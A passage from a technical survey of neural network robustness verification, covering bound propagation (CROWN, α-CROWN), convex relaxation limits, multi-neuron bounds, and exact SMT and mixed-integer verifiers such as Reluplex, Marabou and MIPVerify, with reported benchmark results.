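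Adaptive slopes produced a moderate improvement. Zhang and colleagues measured certified radii on 100 test images per network:

| Network | Ball | Fast-Lin | CROWN | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | L-infinity | 0.0082 | 0.0100 | 21% |
| MNIST, 4 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.189 | 0.228 | 21% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | L-infinity | 0.00134 | 0.00169 | 26% |
| CIFAR-10, 7 layers of 1,024 | L2 | 0.059 | 0.075 | 26% |

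For the L-infinity balls, the average time rose from 1.5 to 3.6 seconds on the MNIST network and from 9 to 17 seconds on the CIFAR-10 network. Each radius is certified against only one randomly chosen incorrect class, so the radius certified against all nine could be smaller.

Back-substitution works for any activation function that fits between two lines. Sigmoid and tanh curve upwards for negative z and downwards for positive z. Where the curve bends downwards, any tangent is an upper bound and the chord between the interval's endpoints is a lower bound. The two swap where it bends upwards. If the interval contains zero, CROWN uses tangents that pass through the endpoints. Zhang and colleagues found that these functions added about 20% to the running time.

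### Optimising the slopes with α-CROWN

Instead of fixing α by a rule, Xu, Zhang and colleagues (2020), in *Fast and Complete*, search for the slopes that give the best bound, a method now known as α-CROWN. Writing L(x, α) for the linear function that back-substitution produces, the problem is:

maximise, over all slopes α between 0 and 1, the smallest value of L(x, α) on the ball.

The dual-norm formula solves the inner part, so ordinary automatic differentiation can compute how the final bound changes with each slope. The program adjusts the slopes slightly in the direction that raises the bound, resets any slope outside [0, 1] to the nearest end, and repeats. For h − ½z in the table, a search that starts from CROWN's slope of 1 would lower α towards ½ and raise the bound from −0.5 towards 0.

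The search may miss the best slopes because the full problem isn't convex. As with PyRAT's multipliers, this cannot make the proof wrong, because every permitted slope gives a valid bound. If the best bound found is still negative, the verifier α,β-CROWN splits the problem into cases, according to *Scaling Neural Network Verification with Tensor Parallelism and Fully Sharded Data Parallelism* (2026). It uses an extension called β-CROWN to include the splits in the backward pass.

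The most widely used implementation is auto_LiRPA, a Python library named for "linear relaxation based perturbation analysis". It computes the bounds automatically for general computational graphs, including transformers and networks with skip connections. LeCates and Wu (2026) report in *The Luna Bound Propagator for Formal Analysis of Neural Networks* that it supplies the bounds for both α,β-CROWN and NeuralSAT, the top two tools in the 2024 and 2025 verification competitions.

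LeCates and Wu wrote Luna, the first C++ implementation of α-CROWN, so that verifiers in other languages would not have to call Python. They compared it with auto_LiRPA on 11 sets of problems from the 2025 competition, with 20 optimisation steps each and a limit of 300 seconds. Luna finished 1,117 of the 1,147 problems and auto_LiRPA 1,030. Most of the difference came from one set of CIFAR-100 networks, where Luna finished 170 of 200 and auto_LiRPA 100. Luna's average bounds were tighter on five sets, equal on four and very slightly looser on two.

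Luna was also faster on every set, but part of the difference is probably start-up time. auto_LiRPA took at least five seconds on average, even on sets that Luna handled in half a second. The comparison ran on ordinary processors, so it doesn't show which is faster on the graphics cards that α-CROWN was designed for. LeCates and Wu measured the width of the bounds, not the number of properties proven, and had not yet built Luna into a complete verifier.

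### The triangle relaxation as a linear program

The approximate star sets of the previous section enclose each unstable ReLU in a triangle. If we impose the triangle's three constraints on every unstable neuron and keep the affine layers as exact equations, minimising the margin over an L-infinity ball becomes a linear program.

Back-substitution quickly finds lower bounds on the solution of this program. The triangle has two lower edges, h ≥ z and h ≥ 0. Adding α times the first inequality to (1 − α) times the second gives h ≥ αz, which is CROWN's lower line. The slope α therefore sets the weights on two of the program's constraints, and choosing slopes corresponds to choosing variables in the program's dual, a companion problem in which every feasible solution gives a valid bound. Xu and colleagues note that, for fixed pre-activation bounds, the best slopes give exactly the linear program's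 answer.

In practice α-CROWN can give tighter bounds than a linear program, because its slopes also affect the pre-activation bounds of deeper layers. A better slope in layer 1 can narrow [l, u] in layer 2, which shrinks the triangles there. A linear program has to fix l and u in advance, since treating them as variables would make the problem nonlinear. In an example by Xu and colleagues, α-CROWN's bounds soon became tighter than those of a linear program that used the initial pre-activation bounds. When they rebuilt the linear program with the improved pre-activation bounds, its result was again slightly tighter than α-CROWN's. α-CROWN can also be one or two orders of magnitude faster than a linear-programming solver, and Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2021) point out in *Beta-CROWN* that such solvers are hard to run in parallel on graphics cards.

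### The limit of relaxing neurons one at a time

α-CROWN's bounds can't be tighter than the triangle relaxation allows, however well it optimises its slopes. The tightest bounds come from solving a linear program for the lower and upper limit of every hidden neuron, layer by layer, and then one more for each rival class. Salman and colleagues proved that no method can do better if it relaxes each ReLU separately, using only the limits l and u on its pre-activation. Such methods include Fast-Lin, DeepZ, CROWN, DeepPoly and the one Wong and Kolter derived from the dual problem in 2018. Starting from the dual of the original, unrelaxed problem doesn't help either, because its best value is the same as the linear program's.

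To find out how much room this limit leaves, Salman and colleagues computed it on actual networks. They compared three methods:

- **LP-Greedy** is Wong and Kolter's fast method, which solves no linear programs.
- **LP-Last** takes the hidden neurons' limits from the fast method and solves only the final linear programs exactly.
- **LP-All** solves every linear program exactly and therefore reaches the limit.

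LP-All solves thousands of linear programs for each image. The whole study required around 100 million of them and more than 22 years of processor time, spread over 1,000 machines.

In one experiment they certified the MNIST test set and also ran a mixed-integer solver for up to an hour per problem. The solver does an exact search over the patterns of on and off neurons. The table shows their results for a network with two hidden layers of 100 neurons, converted to verified accuracy. The last column is the highest value that the known counterexamples allow.

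| Training | ε | LP-Greedy | LP-All | Mixed-integer solver | Highest possible |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | 0.02 | 64.9% | 73.6% | 86.5% | 89.8% |
| Ordinary | 0.03 | 24.2% | 34.3% | 51.3% | 79.6% |
| On PGD attacks | 0.1 | 28.7% | 38.4% | 65.6% | 83.8% |
| For certification | 0.1 | 81.7% | 82.8% | 85.6% | 85.6% |

Exact linear programs add about ten percentage points on the networks in the first three rows, but much of the gap remains. On the network trained on PGD attacks, the mixed-integer solver proved robustness for another 27% of the test images, on which the relaxation had failed, even though the solver ran out of time on many others. The gap nearly vanishes on the network trained for certification, because the training used the LP-Greedy bound.

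A second experiment measured L-infinity radii on ten images from MNIST and ten from CIFAR-10. These are some of the MNIST averages:

| Network and training | LP-Greedy | LP-All | Nearest counterexample found by PGD |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small convolutional, ordinary | 0.015 | 0.019 | 0.053 |
| Small convolutional, on PGD attacks | 0.073 | 0.086 | 0.155 |
| Small convolutional, for certification | 0.153 | 0.161 | 0.227 |
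| 9 layers of 500, on PGD attacks | 0.021 | 0.029 | 0.129 |

Salman and colleagues put the gap between certificate and attack at a factor of 1.5 to 5 on MNIST networks not trained for certification, and 1.5 to 2 on CIFAR-10. Ten images are a small sample, and part of the gap may come from closer counterexamples that PGD missed. That part was probably small, because in the first experiment PGD missed counterexamples for only 1% to 3% of the images on the networks where the mixed-integer solver always finished.

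### Bounding neurons jointly

In the running example, as the previous section showed, separate triangles allow both hidden values to be 1.5ε at a point where both are really ε. Each triangle has to allow for a pre-activation as high as 2ε, but the two neurons can't both get there at once. Since

|z1| + |z2| = |x1 + x2| + |x1 − x2| = 2·max(|x1|, |x2|) ≤ 2ε,

the pair (z1, z2) always lies in a diamond with half the area of the square that the separate limits describe. A ReLU never returns more than the absolute value of its input, so h1 + h2 ≤ |z1| + |z2| ≤ 2ε. The certified radius is now 0.6, which is the robust radius.

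The linear program already restricts z1 and z2 to the diamond because it contains the equations for them in terms of the inputs. It still returns 3ε because the upper edge of each triangle was drawn for one neuron alone. To lower this bound, we need a new constraint on both outputs together. The tightest linear upper bound on h1 + h2 over the diamond is (z1 + z2)/2 + ε, which equals x1 + ε, whereas adding the two separate lines gave x1 + 2ε.

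Singh and colleagues introduced this kind of relaxation in 2019 under the name k-ReLU, and their verifier kPoly uses it. *A Primer on Multi-Neuron Relaxation-based Adversarial Robustness Certification* (2021) describes the idea. For a group of k neurons:

1. Compute a polytope (a region with flat sides) that contains the group's pre-activations, such as the diamond.
2. Cut it into pieces according to which neurons are on.
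3. Apply the ReLUs, which are linear on each piece.
4. Enclose all the results in their convex hull, the smallest convex set that contains them, and add its sides to the linear program as constraints.

On a fully connected network with nine layers of 200 neurons, k-ReLU certified 506 regions, compared with 316 for RefineZono, an earlier verifier that relaxes each neuron separately.

The computation required grows steeply with the size of the group. A group of k neurons can produce 2^k pieces, and their convex hull lies in a space with 2k dimensions, one for each pre-activation and each output. A large layer also contains many possible groups. PRIMA, which Müller and colleagues published in 2022, reduces the computation by approximating the convex hulls, and it handles activation functions other than the ReLU.

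In *Neural Network Verification using Partial Multi-Neuron Relaxation*, Shmuel and Katz (2026) reduce the computation by bounding only a few neurons jointly. They built this into Marabou, a verifier that combines bounds with case splitting. The program first runs DeepPoly. It then scores the unstable neurons with a formula adapted from verifiers' rules for choosing which neuron to split, and selects the top two or three from a single layer. For each selection, it generates inequalities that add or subtract the neurons' outputs. Two neurons allow 4 combinations of signs, three allow 20 and four would allow 72, so they stop at three. To find a valid constant for each inequality, the program bounds every on-off pattern of the selected neurons separately and keeps the loosest result. Linear programs then use the new inequalities to tighten the bounds on all neurons.

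In a small example network from Shmuel and Katz, DeepPoly computes a lower bound of −0.15 on the output, which leaves the property undecided. Adding eight inequalities that jointly constrain two neurons raises the bound to 0.1, which proves the property.

They also tested the method on 344 robustness queries for MNIST networks, with a limit of almost four hours per query. Each query requires the outputs to stay within a fixed distance of their values at the centre, which differs from requiring the label to stay the same. For comparison, they wrote a version that generates joint bounds for nearly all neurons.

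| Network | Queries | Solved with DeepPoly alone | With 2 or 3 neurons jointly | With nearly all neurons jointly |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leaky ReLU, 5 × 100 | 100 | 97 | 100 | 40 |
| Leaky ReLU, 8 × 100 | 100 | 33 | 98 | 0 |
| Leaky ReLU, 14 × 28 | 36 | 26 | 29 | 0 |
| ReLU, sign and max | 36 | 18 | 18 | 0 |
| ReLU, bilinear and softmax | 36 | 10 | 29 | 36 |
| Leaky ReLU and sigmoid | 36 | 18 | 27 | 18 |
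| Total | 344 | 202 | 301 | 94 |

Computing a few joint bounds was clearly worthwhile here, though 65 of the 99 additional queries solved were on one network. Bounding nearly all neurons jointly usually took too long, but it solved every query on the network with bilinear and softmax layers. That version is Shmuel and Katz's own, so the table does not show how kPoly or PRIMA would have performed. DeepPoly alone was faster on many easy queries because the extra bounds weren't needed.

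*The Convex Relaxation Barrier, Revisited* (2020) gets past the limit without joint bounds. It still treats one neuron at a time, but relaxes the ReLU together with the affine function that feeds it. The relaxation can then depend on each of the neuron's inputs, whereas the triangle depends only on their weighted sum. In the running example, h1 = ReLU(x1 + x2) is at most ε + x2 everywhere in the ball, and h2 = ReLU(x1 − x2) is at most ε − x2. Adding these bounds shows that h1 + h2 is at most 2ε, which again gives the exact radius of 0.6. On networks from the ERAN collection, a fast propagation algorithm of this kind outperformed the best method that the single-neuron limit allows.

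### Which networks convex relaxations can analyse exactly

Joint bounds give the exact answer in the running example, but not for every network. A relaxation that handles each layer jointly, but one layer at a time, can fail even on a small network. Suppose the first layer computes ReLU(x) and ReLU(−x) for a single input x between −ε and ε. The sum of these two neurons is |x| and their difference is x. The second layer computes |x| again from the difference, and the output is the sum minus this second |x|, which is always zero.

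At x = ε the first layer's outputs are (ε, 0), and at x = −ε they are (0, ε). Any convex set that contains both points also contains their midpoint, (ε/2, ε/2). At the midpoint, the sum is ε and the difference is 0, so the output would be ε. No input produces this point, but a convex relaxation of the first layer cannot exclude it, no matter how many neurons it treats jointly.

*Expressiveness of Multi-Neuron Convex Relaxations in Neural Network Certification* (2024) proves that multi-neuron relaxations, like single-neuron ones, are incomplete for general ReLU networks, a result it calls a universal convex barrier. It also shows that multi-neuron relaxations can be made exact by adding a polynomial number of specially designed ReLU neurons to the network. This does not make single-neuron relaxations exact.

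Even with single-neuron relaxations, though, precision depends on how the network computes its function. In the running example, h1 + h2 equals x1 + max(|x1|, |x2|), which a ReLU network can compute using |x| = ReLU(x) + ReLU(−x) and max(a, b) = b + ReLU(a − b). Relaxing each ReLU in this network with its own triangle bounds the sum by 2.5ε, which raises the certified radius from 0.4 to 0.48 although the function is the same.

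The other way is to divide the input region into convex pieces and analyse each separately. In the small example, one cut at x = 0 makes every neuron stable on each half, and the bound becomes exactly zero. Single-neuron relaxations can also become exact this way, but they generally need more pieces.

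## Exact answers from SMT and mixed-integer solvers

The relaxations of the last two sections can fail on a robust network because they allow values that no input produces. Exact solvers keep every ReLU as it is. They take a list of constraints that describes a counterexample and search for numbers that satisfy all of them. For the running example, the list is:

- for the ball, −ε ≤ x1 ≤ ε and −ε ≤ x2 ≤ ε
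- for the network, z1 = x1 + x2, z2 = x1 − x2, h1 = ReLU(z1) and h2 = ReLU(z2)
- for the negated property, h1 + h2 ≥ 1.2, so that class B scores at least as high as class A

If such numbers exist, the list is satisfiable and (x1, x2) is a counterexample. Otherwise, the list is unsatisfiable, which proves the network is robust on the ball. With more than two classes, the negated property becomes a list of alternatives, one for each rival class. Ladner and colleagues explain that the verification competition states all its problems as definitions of a counterexample.

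### Four patterns, four linear programs

Once we fix which neurons are on, as exact star analysis does, only linear constraints remain: h1 = z1 and z1 ≥ 0 if h1 is on, or h1 = 0 and z1 ≤ 0 if it is off. Each of the four patterns is then a linear program:

| Neurons on | h1 + h2 | Largest value at ε = 0.5 | Largest value at ε = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| both | 2·x1 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| h1 only | x1 + x2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
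| h2 only | x1 − x2 | 1.0 | 1.4 |
| neither | 0 | 0 | 0 |

At ε = 0.5 no pattern reaches 1.2, so all four cases are infeasible and the network is robust. At ε = 0.7 three patterns reach it. One counterexample is (0.65, 0), where both hidden values are 0.65 and the margin is −0.1.

A solver that can minimise can find the radius without bisection, by treating ε as another variable and finding the smallest value that permits a counterexample. That value is 0.6 for each of the first three patterns, and the fourth has no solution. The L-infinity robust radius is therefore exactly 0.6, which agrees with the exact star sets.

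With many more unstable neurons, a practical solver has to rule out most of the patterns without looking at them one by one.

### SMT solvers

A satisfiability modulo theories (SMT) solver combines a SAT solver, which handles true-or-false choices and their logical consequences, with a theory solver, which checks whether the arithmetic constraints that follow from those choices can all hold. If they can't, the SAT solver backtracks and tries other choices. This arrangement is usually called DPLL(T), after the initials of the four inventors of an early SAT algorithm, with T for "theory".

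The obvious approach is to write each ReLU as "either z ≥ 0 and h = z, or z ≤ 0 and h = 0" and run an existing solver. Katz, Barrett and colleagues (2017) tried this in *Reluplex* on two networks with 300 ReLUs each, using eight simple queries that all had solutions. With a four-hour limit per query, the SMT solvers CVC4 and Z3 solved none, while Yices and MathSat solved two each. Gurobi, a commercial mixed-integer solver, solved three in about a second each and timed out whenever it had to split into cases. Reluplex, the solver they wrote for the purpose, solved all eight in 2 to 93 seconds.

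### How Reluplex searches

Reluplex extends the simplex method, a standard algorithm for linear programs. Simplex keeps a current value for every variable and a set of equations, called a tableau, that express some variables (called basic) in terms of the others. It can change a non-basic variable directly and then recompute the basic ones from the equations. To change a basic variable directly, simplex first swaps that variable with a non-basic one, a step called a pivot. The equations always hold, but a variable may temporarily lie outside its limits. If a basic variable is outside its limits and no non-basic variable can move it back, the problem has no solution.

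Reluplex lets ReLUs fail temporarily too. Each neuron has separate variables z and h, which may disagree for a while. The program first repairs violated limits and then repairs a ReLU by changing either z or h. In the running example at ε = 0.7, the search could go as follows:

| Step | x1 | x2 | z1 | h1 | z2 | h2 | h1 + h2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start with every value at zero | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
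| Raise the sum to its lower limit, using h1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 | 0 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Repair the ReLU of h1 by raising z1 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Bring x1 back to its upper limit | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0 | 1.2 |
| Repair the ReLU of h2 by raising h2 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.0 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.2 |
| Repair the ReLU of h1 by raising h1 | 0.7 | 0.5 | 1.2 | 1.2 | 0.2 | 0.2 | 1.4 |

All constraints now hold, so (0.7, 0.5) is a counterexample, with a margin of −0.2. The search never had to split into cases.

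Repairs can also cycle, with each one breaking another ReLU. Reluplex therefore counts the repairs to each ReLU and, when the count reaches five, splits the problem into one case with z ≥ 0 and one with z ≤ 0. Each ReLU needs at most one split on any branch, so the search always ends.

To prove that no counterexample exists, Reluplex tightens the variables' bounds as it searches. At ε = 0.5, neither hidden value can exceed 1. In a counterexample their sum must be at least 1.2, so each must be at least 0.2. Both neurons are therefore on, so h1 = z1 and h2 = z2, and the sum is 2·x1. But 2·x1 is at most 1, which contradicts the minimum of 1.2. This proof needs no split, and the same argument works for every ε below 0.6. A single zonotope pass reached only 0.4 because it didn't use the assumption that a counterexample exists.

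On real networks some splitting was necessary, but Katz and colleagues often found that after splitting about 10% of the ReLUs, the tightened limits had fixed all the others as active or inactive. When two limits contradict each other, Reluplex also identifies the split that caused the conflict and can undo several splits at once.

### The ACAS Xu study

Katz and colleagues developed Reluplex for ACAS Xu, a collision-avoidance system for unmanned aircraft. The system's original design used a lookup table of more than 2 GB, which is a lot for certified aircraft hardware. A set of 45 networks could replace the table and take up less than 3 MB. Each network has 300 ReLUs in six hidden layers and takes five inputs, which describe the speeds and relative positions of two aircraft. It scores five advisories (clear of conflict, or a weak or strong turn to the left or right), and the system selects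 the one with the lowest score.

Four properties concerned many networks at once:

| Property | Networks | Proven | Counterexample | Timed out | Total hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. With a distant, much slower intruder, the score for "clear of conflict" stays below a threshold | 45 | 41 | 0 | 4 | 110 |
| 2. In the same situation, "clear of conflict" never has the worst score | 36 | 1 | 35 | 0 | 23 |
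| 3. With an intruder straight ahead and approaching, the advice is never "clear of conflict" | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 8 |
| 4. The same for a slower intruder straight ahead and moving away | 42 | 42 | 0 | 0 | 3 |

The violations of property 2 were acceptable behaviour, because the networks are strongly biased towards repeating their previous advisory. Six more properties concerned one network each. Reluplex proved four in 5 to 50 hours and timed out on one that covered almost the whole input range. It found a counterexample to the remaining one, which confirmed a disagreement with the lookup table that simulations had already shown.

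Property 1 required about 1.5 million splits, far fewer than the 2³⁰⁰ conceivable patterns. The nested splits went no deeper than 69 levels on average for any property.

Katz and colleagues also tested local robustness on L-infinity balls around five inputs to one network. These are the results for four of them, with times in seconds:

| Input | ε = 0.025 | ε = 0.05 | ε = 0.075 | ε = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
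| 1 | proven, 609 | counterexample, 24 | counterexample, 239 | counterexample, 135 |
| 2 | proven, 57 | proven, 285 | proven, 1,167 | proven, 5,880 |
| 3 | proven, 53 | proven, 99 | proven, 436 | proven, 863 |
| 5 | proven, 221 | proven, 1,331 | proven, 4,344 | proven, 14,560 |

The robust radii of inputs 1 and 4 both lie between 0.025 and 0.05. Proofs took much longer as the ball grew. For input 5, quadrupling the radius made the proof take 66 times as long. These networks have only five input variables and 300 ReLUs, so the prospects for verifying image classifiers were poor.

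### Planet adds a relaxation of the whole network

*Formal Verification of Piece-Wise Linear Feed-Forward Neural Networks* (Ehlers, 2017) introduced the solver Planet, in which a SAT solver chooses which neurons are on. Before each new choice, Planet solves a linear program to check whether the choices so far are still possible, replacing every undecided ReLU with the triangle relaxation from the earlier sections. Ehlers introduced that relaxation in this paper. If the linear program is infeasible, Planet can discard every pattern that extends the current choices.

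Planet also records why a set of choices failed, as a clause that the SAT solver must respect from then on. Often only a few of the choices are to blame. To find them, Planet uses a method called elastic filtering:

1. Allow each chosen on or off state to be violated, at a cost proportional to the violation.
2. Solve the linear program for the lowest total cost.
3. Make the choice with the largest violation strict again.
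4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the problem becomes infeasible. The strict choices are then contradictory on their own.

Ehlers tested the triangle relaxation on 500 queries about a small network that predicts vehicle collisions. Gurobi and Yices were impractically slow without the relaxation, but when its constraints were added to Gurobi's input, Gurobi was slightly faster than Planet on most queries. Gurobi's poor results in the Reluplex study may therefore have been due as much to the encoding as to the solver.

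On an MNIST network with 1,341 nodes, Planet took 1 minute 47 seconds to prove that changing the brightness of each pixel by up to 8%, excluding a three-pixel border, could not turn one particular 3 into a 4. At 12% it timed out after four hours. Planet accepts any linear constraints on the input, so Ehlers also tried smooth noise, where changes to neighbouring pixels differ by at most 5%. That proof took nine minutes, even though individual pixels could change a great deal.

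Planet has no rule for choosing which neuron to split next, as *Branch and Bound for Piecewise Linear Neural Network Verification* (2019) points out. Much of the work on later solvers went into designing such a rule.

### Marabou

Marabou began in 2019 as a new implementation of Reluplex. *Marabou 2.0* (Wu, Isac and colleagues, 2024) describes the second version, which keeps little of the original procedure. Marabou now runs DeepPoly with the latest bounds at every stage of the search, so each split also tightens the linear bounds on other neurons.

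Marabou has replaced Reluplex's repairs with a method called DeepSoI, which adds up the amounts by which the ReLU constraints are violated and searches the convex relaxation for a point where this total is zero. Such a point satisfies every constraint, so it is a counterexample. If the search stops making progress, Marabou splits on the neuron it estimates will affect the total most. For networks with at most ten inputs, its parallel mode divides the input box instead.

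Marabou 2.0 was at least twice as fast as an early version on 428 of 745 queries from four applications, and at least ten times as fast on 263. Median peak memory fell from 604 MB to 57 MB. One reason is that a split now only changes a variable's bounds, whereas the early version had to add equations and save the whole tableau. Marabou came second in the 2023 verification competition but did not take part in 2026. Its developers continue to extend it, for example with the joint neuron bounds of Shmuel and Katz.

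### What a learned clause saves

Marabou 2.0 still lacked conflict-driven clause learning, the technique that allows modern SAT solvers to handle very large problems. Suppose a solver working on the running example at ε = 0.5 assumes first that h2 is on and then that h1 is off. The sum is now just h2, which is at most 1, so it can't reach 1.2. This contradiction doesn't depend on the assumption about h2, so the solver can learn the clause "h1 is on", which also rules out the pattern with both neurons off.

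Clause learning saves more work as the number of neurons grows. If three of thirty unstable neurons cause a conflict, the learned clause excludes one eighth of all patterns, or about 134 million. These patterns may be scattered over many branches of the search, and without the clause a solver could run into the same conflict in each branch. Clause learning depends on finding short explanations for conflicts, because a clause that lists every choice made so far excludes only the branch that has just failed and saves nothing.

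NeuralSAT, by Duong, Nguyen and Dwyer (2023), in *A DPLL(T) Framework for Verifying Deep Neural Networks*, combines clause learning with the linear bounds of auto_LiRPA. Its main loop has four steps:

1. Assume that some undecided neuron is on or off, and apply every clause that now leaves only one option.
2. Compute bounds under these assumptions. If they show that another neuron is stable, record its state as a consequence.
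3. If the bounds rule out a counterexample, trace the conflict back through the recorded consequences and learn a clause.
4. Return to the latest choice that matters to the clause, skipping any irrelevant choices in between.

If the search takes too long, for example after 300 cases, NeuralSAT restarts with a different order of neurons. It keeps the learned clauses, which hold in any order. Duong and colleagues found that clause learning and restarts together increased the number of problems solved on a difficult benchmark by 53%. NeuralSAT also clearly outperformed Marabou, but the two tools compute their bounds differently, so clause learning may not explain the whole gap.

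Marabou's developers have since added clause learning in a new tool. *PICID* (Isac, Refaeli and colleagues, 2025) connects Marabou to the SAT solver CaDiCaL and extracts each clause from a proof that the current case is impossible. The proof is a weighted sum of constraints that gives a contradiction, so the clause needs to include only the assumptions the proof uses. The tool also writes out its proofs so that a separate program can check them.

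*Incremental Neural Network Verification via Learned Conflicts* (2026) reuses clauses from one query when a later query narrows it. This suits a search for the robust radius, because a pattern with no counterexample in a large ball has none in a smaller ball with the same centre.

### The mixed-integer encoding

A mixed-integer program is a linear program in which some variables must be whole numbers. To encode an unstable ReLU, we add a variable a that must be 0 or 1, and four constraints:

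h ≥ 0, h ≥ z, h ≤ u·a, h ≤ z − l·(1 − a).

If a = 1, the last constraint becomes h ≤ z, which together with h ≥ z gives h = z. If a = 0, the third constraint becomes h ≤ 0, so h = 0. In each case the other upper limit on h has no effect, because l and u are valid bounds on z. Stable neurons need no extra variable.

The solver first lets every a take any value between 0 and 1, which makes the constraints exactly the triangle relaxation. If this linear program is infeasible, the proof is complete. Otherwise the solver picks one of these variables, solves one program with a = 0 and another with a = 1, and repeats the process for each program that is still feasible.

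The bounds l and u determine how early the solver can discard a case. In the running example at ε = 0.5, the exact bounds are −1 and 1. The first linear program allows a sum of 1.5, so the solver has to split, say on h1. With h1 off, the sum is at most 1, which eliminates two patterns at once. With h1 on, the solver must split again on h2 before it can discard both remaining cases, so the proof takes five linear programs in total.

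Now suppose the solver has only valid but loose bounds of −10 and 10 on z1 and z2. With h1 off, the relaxation now allows h2 to be as large as 5.5, so the solver has to split there too. It solves all seven linear programs in the complete search tree. Loose bounds also leave more neurons unstable, and in a large network they can prevent the solver from discarding any branch until it has fixed nearly every neuron. Katz and colleagues had used "a very large positive constant" in place of l and u when they tested Gurobi.

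### MIPVerify on MNIST and CIFAR-10

Tjeng, Xiao and Tedrake (2017), in *Evaluating Robustness of Neural Networks with Mixed Integer Programming*, built the verifier MIPVerify around tight bounds. For each neuron, it first computes an interval bound. If that already shows the neuron to be stable, it stops there, and otherwise it solves linear programs for tighter limits. Tjeng and colleagues measured the effect of each design choice by removing it, using an MNIST network at ε = 0.1:

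| Version | Computing bounds (s) | Main search (s) | Linear programs in main search | Timed out |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full MIPVerify | 3.4 | 0.08 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Linear programs for every neuron, without intervals first | 7.7 | 0.11 | 1.9 | 0% |
| Bounds valid for all images, not just the ball | 1.5 | 56 | 650 | 0.5% |
| The larger of −l and u used for both limits | 4,465 | 133 | 1,279 | 3.0% |

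All figures except the last column are averages per image. The version with bounds for all images also needed about an hour of one-time preparation. In the version with symmetric limits, the looser encoding slowed even the linear programs that compute the bounds.

The main experiments covered complete test sets, with the search limited to 20 minutes per image. The table gives verified accuracy. "Highest possible" is the share of images without a known counterexample, and "earlier" is the best result from previous methods.

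| Network and training | ε | Earlier | MIPVerify | Highest possible | Mean time (s) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MNIST, small convolutional, for certification | 0.1 | 94.2% | 95.6% | 95.6% | 3.5 |
| MNIST, small convolutional, on PGD attacks | 0.1 | none | 92.8% | 95.8% | 136 |
| MNIST, 2 layers of 200, on PGD attacks | 0.1 | 84.6% | 90.3% | 90.3% | 3.7 |
| MNIST, 1 layer of 500, with a semidefinite bound | 0.1 | 65.2% | 69.2% | 85.6% | 312 |
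| MNIST, small convolutional, for certification | 0.4 | 37.5% | 51.0% | 51.0% | 5.1 |
| CIFAR-10, small convolutional, for certification | 2/255 | 46.4% | 49.8% | 50.2% | 22 |
| CIFAR-10, residual, for certification | 8/255 | 21.5% | 22.4% | 22.7% | 15 |

Where the "MIPVerify" and "highest possible" columns agree, MIPVerify settled every test image. These were the first exact figures of this kind for MNIST classifiers. They also showed that testing with attacks can overestimate robustness. On the network at ε = 0.4, a PGD attack left 60.8% of the images apparently robust, almost ten percentage points more than the true figure.

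The residual network has 107,496 ReLUs, far more than any complete verifier had handled before. But its training had made nearly all of them stable, so on average only 1,906 could switch within the ball. The network also mislabels 73% of the test images without an attack. The result therefore doesn't show that exact solvers could handle an ordinary network of this size.

Tjeng and colleagues also found MIPVerify 100 to 1,000 times faster than Reluplex at computing exact L-infinity radii for small MNIST networks. The ratio is approximate because they took Reluplex's times from Weng and colleagues' earlier runs. Much of the speed comes from the underlying solver, Gurobi. Replacing it with an open-source solver raised the average time on the MNIST network in the first row from 3.5 seconds to 19 seconds with Cbc and 36 seconds with GLPK.

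### Which balls the encodings accept

An L-infinity ball is a list of lower and upper limits on the inputs, so it fits any of these solvers directly. An L1 ball is also linear once we add a variable for the absolute change in each coordinate. An L2 ball requires the constraint

(x1 − c1)² + … + (xn − cn)² ≤ ρ²,

where c is the centre. This is quadratic, and the linear arithmetic in Reluplex, Planet and Marabou cannot express it. We could enclose the ball in a larger shape with flat sides, as zonotope methods do, but a counterexample might then lie outside the ball.

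Mixed-integer solvers can handle the L2 case if they support quadratic problems. Tjeng and colleagues minimise the squared distance to a misclassified input, using the same binary variables and ReLU constraints. Each pattern of on and off neurons then gives a convex quadratic program instead of a linear one. The number of patterns stays the same, so this doesn't help with large networks.

### Where running time explodes

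MIPVerify's running time depends more on the number of unstable neurons than on a network's total size. It took 3.5 seconds per image on the small convolutional MNIST network trained for certification, which had 121 unstable neurons on average, and 136 seconds on a network that had the same 4,804 ReLUs but was trained on PGD attacks and had 546 unstable neurons. Running time also depends on how many rival classes the initial bounds can rule out. They ruled out none for the slowest network in the table, which has one layer of 500 neurons. The semidefinite bound used to train that network proved robustness for 372 images on which the exact search had run out of time.

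Averages also hide large differences in difficulty between images. On the MNIST network with two layers of 200 units, MIPVerify settled more than half of the test images without splitting, but had to solve 103,481 linear programs for one image.

A slightly larger ball can make a solvable problem impractical to solve, as it did for Planet between 8% and 12%. On the certification-trained MNIST network, the number of unstable neurons rose sharply once ε exceeded 0.102, just beyond the training radius of 0.1. Proofs also tend to get harder as the ball approaches the robust radius, because the smallest margin is then close to zero and even a small relaxation error forces another split.

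Exact encodings are still used when the number of cases is manageable. Ladner and colleagues report that α,β-CROWN, the winner of the 2026 competition, still uses a mixed-integer program for smaller networks, with bounds from α-CROWN. For larger networks, it splits the problem into cases itself and uses fast bound propagation on a graphics card at each step instead of a linear program.

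## Branch and bound with fast bounds

The strongest general verifiers today use branch and bound. They split a problem into cases and bound thousands of them at once on a graphics card, with backward passes like CROWN's. The search works like this:

1. Compute a lower bound on the margin over the whole ball. If it is positive, the proof is complete.
2. Otherwise, split the problem into two subproblems that together cover the ball.
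3. Bound all new subproblems in one batch and discard those with a positive bound.
4. Split the rest and repeat until no subproblem is left, a counterexample turns up or time runs out.

In the running example at ε = 0.5, the search goes through the same five cases as a mixed-integer solver, with a linear bound on h1 + h2 in place of each linear program. A case is proven once its bound is below 1.2:

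| Subproblem | Upper bound on h1 + h2 | Its largest value | Outcome |
|---|---|---|---|
| Whole ball | x1 + 1 | 1.5 | split on x1 + x2 |
| x1 + x2 ≤ 0 | (x1 − x2)/2 + 0.5 | 1.0 | proven |
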